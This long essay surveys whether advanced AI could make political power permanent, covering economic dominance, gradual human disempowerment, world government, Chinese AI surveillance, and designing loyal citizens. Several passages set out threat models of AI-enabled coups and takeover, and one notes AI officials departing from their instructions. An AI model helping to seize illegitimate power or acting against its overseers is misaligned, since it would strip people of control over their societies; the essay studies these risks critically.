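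Trade makes the argument harder to make, because other countries could trade freely among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so their combined economy would then outgrow America's. To outgrow the rest, a country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies already have more than half.

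Davidson takes more seriously the objection that other countries could catch up by copying. They could buy the leader's robots and take them apart instead of inventing their own. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to, say, German factories, which have the workers and machines that the companies lack. German firms would then be building the new robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block a large amount of profitable trade, even with friendly democracies. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a determined and well-coordinated effort, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one. He thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do so.

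A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much less copying. If AI systems did all the important research, no human would know the secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a sufficient head start could then outgrow everybody else, provided they didn't attack it or cut off its trade. But a country about to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to do one or the other. The argument also covers only secrets, and other countries could still copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

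A country could also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have by far the largest economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia kept most of that land through several changes of regime, including the fall of the tsars who had conquered it.

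Russia's history also shows a weakness in relying on economic dominance, which can last while governments come and go. It could therefore make a country's position permanent without keeping its rulers in power. Economic dominance may not even bring control over other countries, since a state as poor as North Korea can deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. A country with 99 per cent of world output would still need a reliable defence against such weapons before it could dictate to everyone else.

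### Could people lose power without anyone seizing it?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody planned it. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because states and companies can't function without people. A government that needs skilled workers to tax has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a large army has a reason to give its soldiers the vote.

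AI could weaken these incentives one decision at a time. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that lets AI make the decisions because it is faster. Wages shrink as a share of income, so consumers have less influence over what companies produce. The government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits and has less to fear from a strike. At each stage, those who resist tend to lose out to those who don't. Voters could ask the government to step in, but the companies that profit from automation would by then have more money for lobbying.

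In the mildest outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might live quite comfortably. They would have higher incomes, less crime and better public services, and they would still vote, but their votes would have little effect on what AI-run ministries did. In the worst case, people would be unable to afford land and energy because machines could use both more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent in either case, and that aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not prevent it, because the owners would face the same competition.

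The best historical comparison is probably "rentier states", whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. Saudi Arabia's monarchy has never needed to bargain with taxpayers the way European kings did. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. And oil didn't save the Shah of Iran. In late 1978 his oil workers went on strike, and he lost much of his income just as the protests against him reached their height. A state with fully automated industry would not depend on workers in this way.

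*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If tens of millions of people lost their livelihoods, political trouble would probably follow long before AI could contain it, and a frightened government might slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that any country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Both could happen, and the result would then depend on whether the major powers managed to slow down together.

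This process would not necessarily make anyone's rule permanent. It might leave power with a few owners of AI companies, with a government that no longer answers to anybody, or with AI systems whose combined behaviour nobody chose. But it would remove obstacles to a later takeover, because a coup would meet less resistance once the economy no longer depended on the public for work such as running power stations.

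### Would a world government become a tyranny?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid progress could produce a world government in two ways. One country or coalition could become stronger than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to share authority out of fear of new weapons or of racing each other. They think such a government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

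Immanuel Kant thought a single world state would not last. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as the territory they cover expands. A universal monarchy would therefore turn into a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of goodness in its subjects and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that kept the peace among themselves. He thought differences of language and religion would help keep peoples apart.

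Kant's reasoning suited the eighteenth century, when an order to a distant province could take months to arrive and the governor there could ignore it. Telegraphs and aircraft have since made distance less important, and AI officials might remove the problem of disobedient governors. The second half of his prediction, that a despotism wears out the people it depends on, resembles Arendt's argument about tyranny and shares its weakness of giving no timescale.

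In the twentieth century Leo Strauss and Alexandre Kojève argued over whether a world state would satisfy the people in it. Kojève taught Hegel's philosophy in Paris in the 1930s and later became a senior French trade official. He believed that people fight mainly because they want others to recognise their worth. He thought history would end in a "universal and homogeneous state", in which every citizen recognised every other as free and equal. This state would be permanent because nobody would have a good reason to rebel or want to change it.

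Strauss, a political philosopher, replied in a later edition of his book *On Tyranny*. He doubted that recognition would satisfy everyone, because the most spirited people would want something to strive for. He thought some would revolt even without a programme, and that this might be the only noble thing left to do. He also expected the state to need a tyrant, who would suppress philosophy because it questions everything. Philosophers under earlier tyrants could hide or flee abroad, but a universal tyrant with modern technology could hunt them down anywhere. Strauss thought it would be better for the state to collapse and history to start again than for the state to last forever.

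Kojève and Strauss disagreed more about what people want than about what a world state could do. If Strauss was right, the state would constantly need the police he described, and whether it lasted would depend on how effective they were. It would have little need for them if people were as Kojève thought. Neither had much evidence, and Strauss may have generalised from philosophers, who are not typical citizens.

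More recent critics worry that a world government would leave no other countries as alternatives. Caplan fears it because there would be no freer countries whose example could disillusion its officials. The law professor Ilya Somin stresses that its subjects would have nowhere to go. People have often escaped bad governments by moving, and governments that want to keep their taxpayers have a reason to treat them better. A world government could remove both the escape and the incentive. Both critics worry that the usual remedies would be gone if a world government became oppressive, though neither claims that it would start out that way.

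Bostrom makes the strongest case on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from ordinary materials. A few people out of billions would have used them, and no city would have been safe.

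Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology could survive only by stopping nearly everyone from misusing it and making all states cooperate. One possible measure is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human monitors to suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building this now. He acknowledges that it could help a despot, and that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end. But he argues that refusing all global surveillance is also risky.

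Caplan warned that fear of other catastrophes could persuade people to accept a world government. The choice between risking catastrophe and accepting such a government is less stark if states can control a dangerous technology without watching everyone. Inspectors already monitor nuclear material without listening to people's conversations. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a similar approach to AI, a treaty under which states would put large clusters of chips in monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. But the monitoring might expand. Barnett says lasting restraint would probably also require limits on research, and one way to enforce these is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

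### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most of these arguments concern machines that nobody has built yet. The evidence is better on surveillance tools that governments already use, especially in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local officials there buy facial-recognition AI because of unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They checked whether a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest than it otherwise would have.

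An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Going by the paper's summary figures, that is very roughly two-thirds of an extra contract after 18 extra incidents. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest and hardly at all before it, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. Prefectures with more unrest may have differed in other ways, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, which local politics can't influence. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

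Showing that the technology works is harder, because officials buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. They found that protest-prone weather caused less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition, as we would expect if the technology suppresses protest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because the better-equipped prefectures were richer or better run.

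Security agencies that bought more of the technology hired fewer police afterwards, and more of the new recruits did skilled desk jobs, which is some evidence that rulers will need fewer people. Companies that received a contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Autocracy and innovation may therefore strengthen each other, at least in this industry, whereas Caplan expected isolated dictatorships to fall behind.

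Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not mainly depend on AI. Their measure of unrest comes from news reports. They argue that Chinese censors have mostly allowed reports of local protests, but if better-equipped police also kept protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. The study covers seven years in which a strong government faced scattered local protests, a much easier test than a nationwide revolt.

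Newer evidence suggests that surveillance helps Chinese officials without making them secure. Cameras alone seem mainly to move protests a few streets away, while facial recognition reduces the number across a city. People may also obey more when surveillance is new, then less as they get used to it. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) treat public acceptance as a balance of risks and benefits, which depends on how intrusive a measure is and whether people realise that the state wants it for control. If so, a government that openly used its street cameras against protesters might lose some of the goodwill it had gained by using them to catch thieves.

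Officials plan to go further. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for systems that would help local authorities decide whom to watch. One would class people as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had been out of steady work for over a year, or had apparently not left home for a week. Nobody knows how many of these systems will come into use. The criteria would probably also cause many false alarms by flagging people who are merely unemployed or ill.

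### Why rulers might still fail

The preference falsification that Kuran described also misleads the ruler, who can't tell whom to trust or how much trouble is coming. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported imaginary harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain from villages that were already starving.

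In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this worse. A system that learns from censored newspapers and cautious social media posts will mostly learn what people think it is safe to say, and a ruler may trust its answers because they come from a machine. This argument applies better to opinions than to actions. Cameras can count the people in a square, and satellites can measure a harvest, without relying on reports from local officials. Replacing officials with AI would also remove many of the people who have a reason to lie. AI could therefore give a ruler much better information about what his subjects do, but leave him poorly informed about what they would do if they had the chance.

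Surveillance failed to prevent China's 2022 protests, for example, but it made joining them more dangerous. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* recounts how anger about the government's COVID lockdowns grew over months, despite heavy censorship and surveillance, until crowds holding blank sheets of paper openly criticised the national leadership. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But the Party stayed in power, and police used phone records to trace some of the protesters.

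Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, similarly thinks that AI can make the Party less dependent on human police, but that its main weakness will still be how unpredictable the Chinese people are, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship. This is close to what Arendt meant by spontaneity. It gives us reason to expect surprise challenges to the government, but they may not succeed, because a government with a loyal robot army could still win after being caught off guard.

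The tools of control also spread to other people. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people, so a large surveillance database can become a liability for the state that built it. Cheap drones have helped insurgents as well as armies. Whether this continues with more advanced AI depends on how many people can run it. If a ruler's opponents have systems nearly as good as his, AI may have little effect on who wins, but if theirs are years behind, having AI may not help them much.

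Foreign rivals would probably react before one country became unbeatable. They could form alliances, steal the technology or attack first. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack. But rivals would have to notice the danger in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Faster events would make it harder to organise a coalition against a would-be world ruler, and easier to start a war by mistake.

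### Who controls advanced AI in 2026?

Control over making AI is very concentrated. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and equipment. A government that controlled those places could decide who trains the most capable systems.

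By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The best models available for anyone to download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. If that continued, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train now would need only one in roughly 3 to 10 years. A monopoly on today's AI would therefore not last long by itself, though a group could keep a monopoly on the best AI for as long as it stayed ahead of others.

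Proposals for dealing with this differ on whether to concentrate or spread out the hardware that AI depends on. Barnett wants states to keep the chip supply chain concentrated and to gather existing chips into monitored sites, so that governments can stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best systems, so that nobody can monopolise them. These aims are partly compatible, since several countries could each host monitored data centres. But any arrangement that lets governments switch off everyone's AI also gives a group seeking power a reason to take control of it.

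Some AI developers have written rules against their models helping people seize power. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models forbids them to help any person or group take extreme and illegitimate control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such takeovers have always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable and the actions are open. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, said the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

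With its rule, Anthropic is trying to restore Hume's constraint by building machines that refuse as a conscientious soldier would. The rule requires more than obeying the law, so it might have worked against the Enabling Act, where a purely legal test would have failed. But the company that writes the rule also trains the model, and outsiders can't easily check that a system in private use follows the published text. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says it has specialised models to which the constitution doesn't fully apply.

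Governments have said less about this danger than about others. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The list omits a seizure of power by the people who run an AI project or a government. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of facial recognition, but exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, a 2023 Defense Department directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement keeps people involved in decisions to fire, but the directive has no rule for what a weapon should do if the person giving the order is carrying out a coup.

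## Could people be designed to accept their rulers, and would that be totalitarianism?

If Hume was right that every government depends on opinion, a ruler could make himself safe by controlling people's opinions. No one has ever gained that much control over a whole population through camps, schools or thought reform. Since the 1930s, writers have asked whether biology and psychology could eventually make it possible, and more recently whether AI could.

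### Huxley and Orwell

In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) imagined a World State that grows its citizens in bottles, fits each for a job before birth and teaches them slogans in their sleep. Those who still feel unhappy take a drug called soma. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that clubs and firing squads were inefficient, and that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule over slaves who needed no coercion "because they love their servitude".

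Huxley thought that to make people accept their rulers, governments would need better methods of suggestion, starting in infancy and later using drugs. They would also need a science of human differences, so that nobody ended up in a job that gave them dangerous thoughts, and a harmless but more enjoyable substitute for alcohol. In the long run, they would need eugenics to standardise people. He had set *Brave New World* six hundred years in the future, but by 1946 he thought something like it could arrive within a century.

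Huxley and George Orwell each doubted that the kind of tyranny the other described would last. In *Freedom and Happiness* (1946), a review of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, Orwell complained that the people at the top of Huxley's society have no strong motive for staying there, since they enjoy neither power nor cruelty. He also found life there so pointless that he could hardly believe such a society would endure. He preferred *We*, in which citizens of the twenty-sixth century live in glass houses under police supervision but still fall in love and plot. When they rebel, the authorities start destroying the part of the brain responsible for imagination. The narrator has the operation, betrays his friends and calmly watches the police torture the woman he loved.

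In October 1949, after reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Huxley wrote to Orwell that he doubted rulers could keep a boot on people's faces indefinitely (the blog xirdalium reproduces the letter as *huxley to orwell*). He expected rulers to find within a generation that infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs worked better than prisons and satisfied their lust for power just as well.

That forecast was wrong. Dictators a generation later still relied on prisons, and no government has ruled by hypnosis. But Orwell's objection about pointlessness isn't very strong either, because it assumes citizens would mind a pointless life, and Huxley's rulers have conditioned their citizens not to. His objection about motive is harder to answer. Somebody has to run the hatcheries, and if rulers had removed ambition from everyone, including their own successors, they might find that nobody cared enough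 to do it.

### What would guide the designers?

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, had already asked what would motivate such rulers in 1943, in the last of the three lectures in *The Abolition of Man* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). Lewis argues that "man's conquest of nature" always means the power of some people over others. Whoever owns the aeroplanes and radio stations decides who may use them, and everyone else can be a target for bombs and propaganda.

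Lewis then notes that every generation influences the next, but also rejects some of what it inherited. If one generation learned to use eugenics and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker than it was. They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided how they used them. Lewis imagines this happening in the thirtieth century, with a few hundred people deciding for billions. He was describing something very like global value lock-in, decades before anyone used the term.

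Lewis calls the few hundred "conditioners". He says earlier teachers passed on a shared traditional morality, which he calls the Tao, that they also had to obey. The conditioners would stand outside it, because they would be choosing what kind of conscience people have. If they are deciding whether future people should have a sense of duty, they can't appeal to their own duty, because duty is what they are thinking of abolishing. They can't appeal to any other idea of the good either, because they are also deciding whether to keep that. They can then only follow whichever impulse is strongest, which Lewis traces to "heredity, digestion, the weather". Everyone else would live under those impulses, and he doubts that they would be kind.

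Lewis's argument shows that nobody can choose a morality without already having some standard, but not that people who could alter consciences would lose their own. A mother who learns that hormones cause part of her love for her baby usually goes on loving it. A religious zealot with the conditioners' powers would probably give everybody his religion without ever feeling the difficulty Lewis describes. Lewis answers that the zealot would still be subject to the morality he inherited, and so would not have completed the conquest of human nature. That is true by Lewis's definition, but the zealot's descendants would have no more choice about their values than if he had completed it.

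Lewis's argument also creates a problem for conditioners who want a permanent order. If they followed passing impulses, they would keep changing what they made, so they would have to fix their own motives as well as everyone else's. Strong self-modification, MacAskill's term for the ability to choose precisely what one believes and wants, would let them do so, but they would have to choose with the motives they already had. MacAskill says that people's final values could depend heavily on their first choices about how to change themselves. On both accounts, the values of the very distant future could depend on what a few people happened to want at the start.

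### Breeding loyal citizens

In a passage from a 2008 chapter, quoted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Bryan Caplan considered genetics mainly as a way to solve the succession problem. He suggested that a moderate totalitarian regime could use genetic tests to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious one could sterilise or kill carriers of "anti-party" genes, or take over reproduction entirely, breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. He thought a secret sceptic would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top.

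A commenter on Econlib (2005), where Caplan had outlined the chapter, objected that genetic engineering looked very improbable for this purpose and that selective breeding was out of the question. Some arithmetic supports the point about breeding. Breeders predict how much a trait will change in each generation by multiplying its heritability by how far the chosen parents differ from the average. Twin studies in several democracies attribute very roughly 40 per cent of the variation in political attitudes to genes. Suppose rebelliousness is equally heritable and follows a bell curve, and the state prevents the most rebellious tenth of each generation from having children.

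The remaining parents would be about 0.2 standard deviations more docile than average, which makes their children about 0.08 standard deviations more docile. At that rate, shifting the average by three standard deviations would take almost forty generations, or about a thousand years. If only the most docile tenth had children, four or five generations would be enough, but each couple would then need twenty children to keep the population from shrinking.

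Even after the shift, a country of 100 million would have about 135,000 people at least as rebellious as today's average person. Only about five would be more rebellious than 99 per cent of people are now. A ruler could not be certain that everyone would accept their rule, but the shift might be enough for Caplan's purpose, since a regime mainly has to worry about the few officials who could inherit power.

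Caplan proposes leaving genetic choices to parents as a safeguard. He expects parents to want healthier and cleverer children but otherwise to differ as much as they do now, whereas a government would try to breed out dissent. This is reasonable if parents choose freely, but they often want their children to share their beliefs and fit in with their neighbours.

### What can designers do in 2026?

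Some of Huxley's technologies already exist. Francis Fukuyama noted in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that in vitro fertilisation, surrogate motherhood and mind-altering drugs had arrived or were close. Clinics also routinely test embryos for serious genetic diseases. In 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began offering to compare embryos by predicted traits, including IQ.

The gains from choosing an embryo this way are small. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that a couple who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a child about 2.5 centimetres taller, or with an IQ about 2.5 points higher, than if they had picked at random. Predictions have improved since then, but they still require genetic data from huge numbers of people and a reliable measure of the trait. Nobody has such a measure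 for willingness to obey a dictator. Peter Hatemi and colleagues studied more than 12,000 pairs of twins in 2014 and found that genes influence political ideology, but they could not identify any individual variants responsible.

Editing embryos is less advanced than choosing among them. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children born from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to alter a single gene to protect them against HIV. A trait like loyalty would probably depend on thousands of genes and on what happened to the child after birth.

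Doctors can change an adult's preferences by stimulating the brain, but they can't yet choose the result. In 2014 a Dutch team led by Mariska Mantione described a man whose doctors had implanted electrodes to treat his severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. About six months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash and listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this, and a surgeon would not have known how to produce it deliberately, let alone how to make him love a political party. Newer implants, such as Neuralink's, let paralysed people control a computer by thinking, but they mostly read signals for movement rather than alter beliefs.

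AI systems are a partial exception, because companies already train them to have particular preferences. The results aren't dependable, as OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. As of 2026, companies have not fully solved the engineering problem of making a machine loyal, and designing a loyal human being is still conjecture.

### Would designed citizens need watching?

MacAskill thinks that after AGI most new beings will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and that people will probably be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. He expects a future dictator's subjects to approve of the dictator because they were designed to. He concludes that "a post-AGI global dictatorship need not involve totalitarianism", since a ruler who is certain that his citizens will never rebel has no need to watch or control them.

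In this sentence, MacAskill evidently associates totalitarianism with surveillance and coercion. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) presents the danger in the same way, describing dictators who use AI to watch their populations and entrench their rule. Huxley would have disagreed with this use of the word, since he called a society of contented slaves the most efficient kind of totalitarianism. Caplan also gives a reason to resist MacAskill's wording. He argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A regime that could manufacture willing servants would achieve the same goal without the brutality.

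MacAskill's ruler would also have to control much that past dictators left alone. If people could have children or build AI systems at home without permission, some of those children or systems might rebel, so the state would have to supervise every birth and every new AI system. Citizens might have more privacy than the people in Orwell's novel, but only because officials would already have decided what they would want to do in private.

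"For certain" is also a high standard. If designers made a mistake with only one person in a million, a world of ten billion people would still contain ten thousand potential rebels. The ruler could tolerate them if he had a loyal robot police force to deal with them, but the police would first have to find them. He would also start with billions of people whom nobody had designed. Unless he killed them or changed their brains, he would need ordinary repression or persuasion for most of a century.

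People who don't intend to rebel can still bring down an order. Martin Luther, a monk, wrote his theses in 1517 to correct abuses in the Church, but he ended up splitting it. Gorbachev wanted to save Soviet socialism, but his reforms helped end it. A ruler could try to prevent such accidents by making people incapable of starting anything important, but he would then lose useful inventions and reforms too. If he left them inventive, he might still want to monitor even the most loyal, because they could undermine the order by accident.

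### Is it totalitarianism in Arendt's sense?

Neither Arendt nor MacAskill compares a society of designed citizens with totalitarianism as Arendt defined it, so the comparison in the table is an inference from her definitions. It assumes that the designers have succeeded and that the generation they didn't design has died.

| Feature | In Arendt's account | With citizens designed to be loyal |
|---|---|---|
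| Terror | The essence of the system, which grows as opposition shrinks | Unnecessary |
| Ideology | Rulers deduce everything from one premise and ignore experience | Optional, since citizens need no argument to be loyal |
| Constant motion | The movement can never stop or settle | Absent, because the rulers want things to stay as they are |
| Enemies | Rulers must keep finding new ones | None needed at home |
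| Loneliness | Leaves people with nothing to hold on to except logic | Avoidable, since designers could give people friends and the capacity to enjoy them |
| Superfluous people | Rulers treat whole groups as disposable | Designers could replace anyone with somebody equally satisfactory |
| Spontaneity | The camps try to destroy it and never fully succeed | Might be missing from birth |

Terror and motion are the biggest differences between totalitarianism and a society of people designed to accept their rulers. Arendt called terror the essence of totalitarian government, so by her definition a society without it is not totalitarian. Such a society would have no camps or forced confessions to imaginary crimes. Most people would surely prefer living there to living under Stalin, which is a good reason not to use the same word for both.

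Alexis de Tocqueville's idea of a mild despotism seems to fit better. His chapter *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear* (1840) contrasts it with the rule of the Roman emperors, who were violent but interfered with few people. He thought a despotism in a modern democracy would reach everyone and "degrade men without tormenting them". Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* describes people who keep the outward forms of liberty but behave like timid animals, with the government as their shepherd. The government moulds each of them as it pleases and covers society with a network of small rules.

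But Tocqueville's citizens once had a will of their own, which their government softened. They or their children could conceivably recover it if the rules went away, whereas people designed never to want anything their rulers dislike would not have had such a will in the first place.

This supports the opposite reading, that a society of designed citizens would complete total domination. In the camps, the rulers were trying to produce people who could no longer begin anything. Arendt wrote in *Ideology and Terror* that terror had to eliminate the source of freedom, which is that people are born and can make new beginnings. Terror does this poorly because it can only be used on people after they are born, and they may recover if it stops. A designer could remove the capacity for new beginnings before birth. On this reading, the absence of terror would show only that the rulers had found a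 better method.

Arendt's later work partly supports each side. In the prologue to *The Human Condition*, she worried about scientists who hoped to manufacture improved human beings, which she saw as a rebellion against human life as people have received it. Near the end of the book, she wrote that the trouble with theories that reduce people to predictable behaviour is "not that they are wrong but that they could become true". She feared the modern age might end in a deadly passivity. But she connected this with a society of employees and consumers, without camps or a leader, and did not call it totalitarian. She evidently thought spontaneity could disappear in more than one way.

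Such a society would seem to have a different form of government from Hitler's or Stalin's, but it could do what Arendt most feared from theirs. The difference matters for permanence because a calm society whose members liked each other and cooperated happily would have neither the constant motion nor the loneliness that made totalitarianism, as Arendt described it, look unstable. Of her reasons for hope, only natality might still apply.

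### Would designed people still be beginners?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used natality in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) to argue against designing children. He thought people can see their lives as their own only if no one else decided from the start what they would be like. A child whose parents chose her talents might feel that someone else's plan was built into her. She could challenge her upbringing by arguing with her parents, but she could not challenge her genes in that way.

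According to Bennett (2021), Habermas distinguishes his version of natality from Arendt's, which he presents as based directly on the biological fact of birth. If birth alone makes someone a beginner, designed children are beginners too. But Habermas thinks a beginning must also be outside other people's control, in which case design threatens it. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* sees some force in Habermas's worry about becoming part of someone else's project, but doubts that natality adds much to it beyond a sharp division between nature and culture.

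Ordinary children don't choose their genes or parents any more than designed ones do, so it's not obvious why only the designed ones should count as unfree. The important difference for politics is that nobody picks ordinary children's genes to get a particular result. An ordinary dictator therefore gets a fresh mixture of temperaments in every generation, some of them bad for him. That would still be true if parents chose only their children's height and health, but not if the state chose everyone's attitude to authority. Natality would then remain a biological fact but would no longer be a reason for hope, as it was for Arendt.

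It is less clear whether AI citizens or officials could be beginners in Arendt's sense. She thought each newcomer matters partly because nobody else has ever been the same, so a thousand copies of one AI official would not count as a thousand newcomers. In *The Human Condition* she treated the computers of the 1950s as substitutes for brain power, as other machines are for muscle, and she presumably would have said that they don't act at all. But she was writing about calculating machines, and we can't tell from her argument what she would have thought of systems that converse, make plans and sometimes do things their makers never wanted.

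For Arendt, people act, and so begin something new, when they show others who they are and take part in a shared world. A machine does not do this merely by behaving unexpectedly, since a faulty lift does that too. Whether an AI system could act in Arendt's sense depends partly on whether it has its own point of view, which nobody knows how to test. But an AI official that departs from its instructions is a danger to a ruler whether it has malfunctioned or changed its mind.

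### Lock-in without a dictator

A world could lock in its values without anyone ruling it. Two countries might sign a treaty and agree that all their military and police AI will enforce it. MacAskill says they would need a way to verify this, and thinks it should eventually be possible if experts learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Both countries might benefit from not having to fight or arm against each other. A treaty that divided up the star systems could matter even more. For example, if governments auctioned them, the richest bidders at the time might keep their advantage indefinitely.

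Values could also become fixed if parents and AI companies all followed the prevailing morality of their time. MacAskill thinks there might be strong social pressure on people to give themselves an unshakeable horror of views that their community regards as, say, racist or communist. The same pressure could apply to how they design their children.

Suppose 60 per cent of parents hold the prevailing view on a moral question and 40 per cent reject it. If all of them design children who agree with them, and have equally large families, the split stays at 60 to 40 forever. But if one in twenty dissenting parents gives in to pressure in each generation, and nobody moves the other way, only about 4 per cent still dissent after 45 generations. Without design, some children of the majority would disagree with their parents and replace the lost dissenters. So Caplan's advice to leave the choice to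 parents would avoid a breeding programme run by a tyrant, but it might still end in uniformity.

One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, doubts that several immortal powers with conflicting values would settle into a fixed arrangement. They might fight until one destroyed the others, or some might create new beings with different values. The future would then be no more settled than the course of evolution. The objection is fair where powers can still attack each other or somebody wants variety, but it is weaker if they have all accepted a treaty that their own armies will enforce against them.

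These cases need no leader, movement or camps, so Arendt's concept of totalitarianism does not cover them. Her phrase "rule by nobody", which she used for bureaucracy, comes closer. She warned that such rule could be among the cruellest because nobody can be held responsible. Her view of promises also applies to permanent treaties. In *The Human Condition* she called promises "islands of certainty" in an uncertain future, and thought they lose their power to bind when people try to cover the whole future with them. That is plausible as long as keeping a promise depends on the people who made it or their heirs, but a treaty enforced by machines could go on binding both countries after everyone in them regretted it.

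## How likely is a permanent order?

Few people have put a number on the chance of a permanent political order, and those who have were estimating different things. Bryan Caplan estimated the chance of a very long world tyranny in a 2008 passage that he reposted on Econlib. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough estimate for the next century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman judged only whether such stability is possible in their report for Forethought. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought estimates how much this century will settle about the value of the future.

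| Estimate by | What it is an estimate of | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government arises within 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 years or more | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Somebody uses new technology to make totalitarian rule permanent, within about a century | 0.3% |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | A society could stay stable for a trillion years, if no aliens interfere | More likely than not |
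| MacAskill | Expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value | About a third |

### What the figures measure

Caplan also gave figures for particular circumstances, which 80,000 Hours reprints. If genetic tests for personality became cheap and accurate, he would lower his estimate to 3 per cent provided parents stayed free to choose, and raise it to 10 per cent if governments regulated the technology extensively. His estimate changes much more with the number of countries. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if that number doesn't fall during the thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

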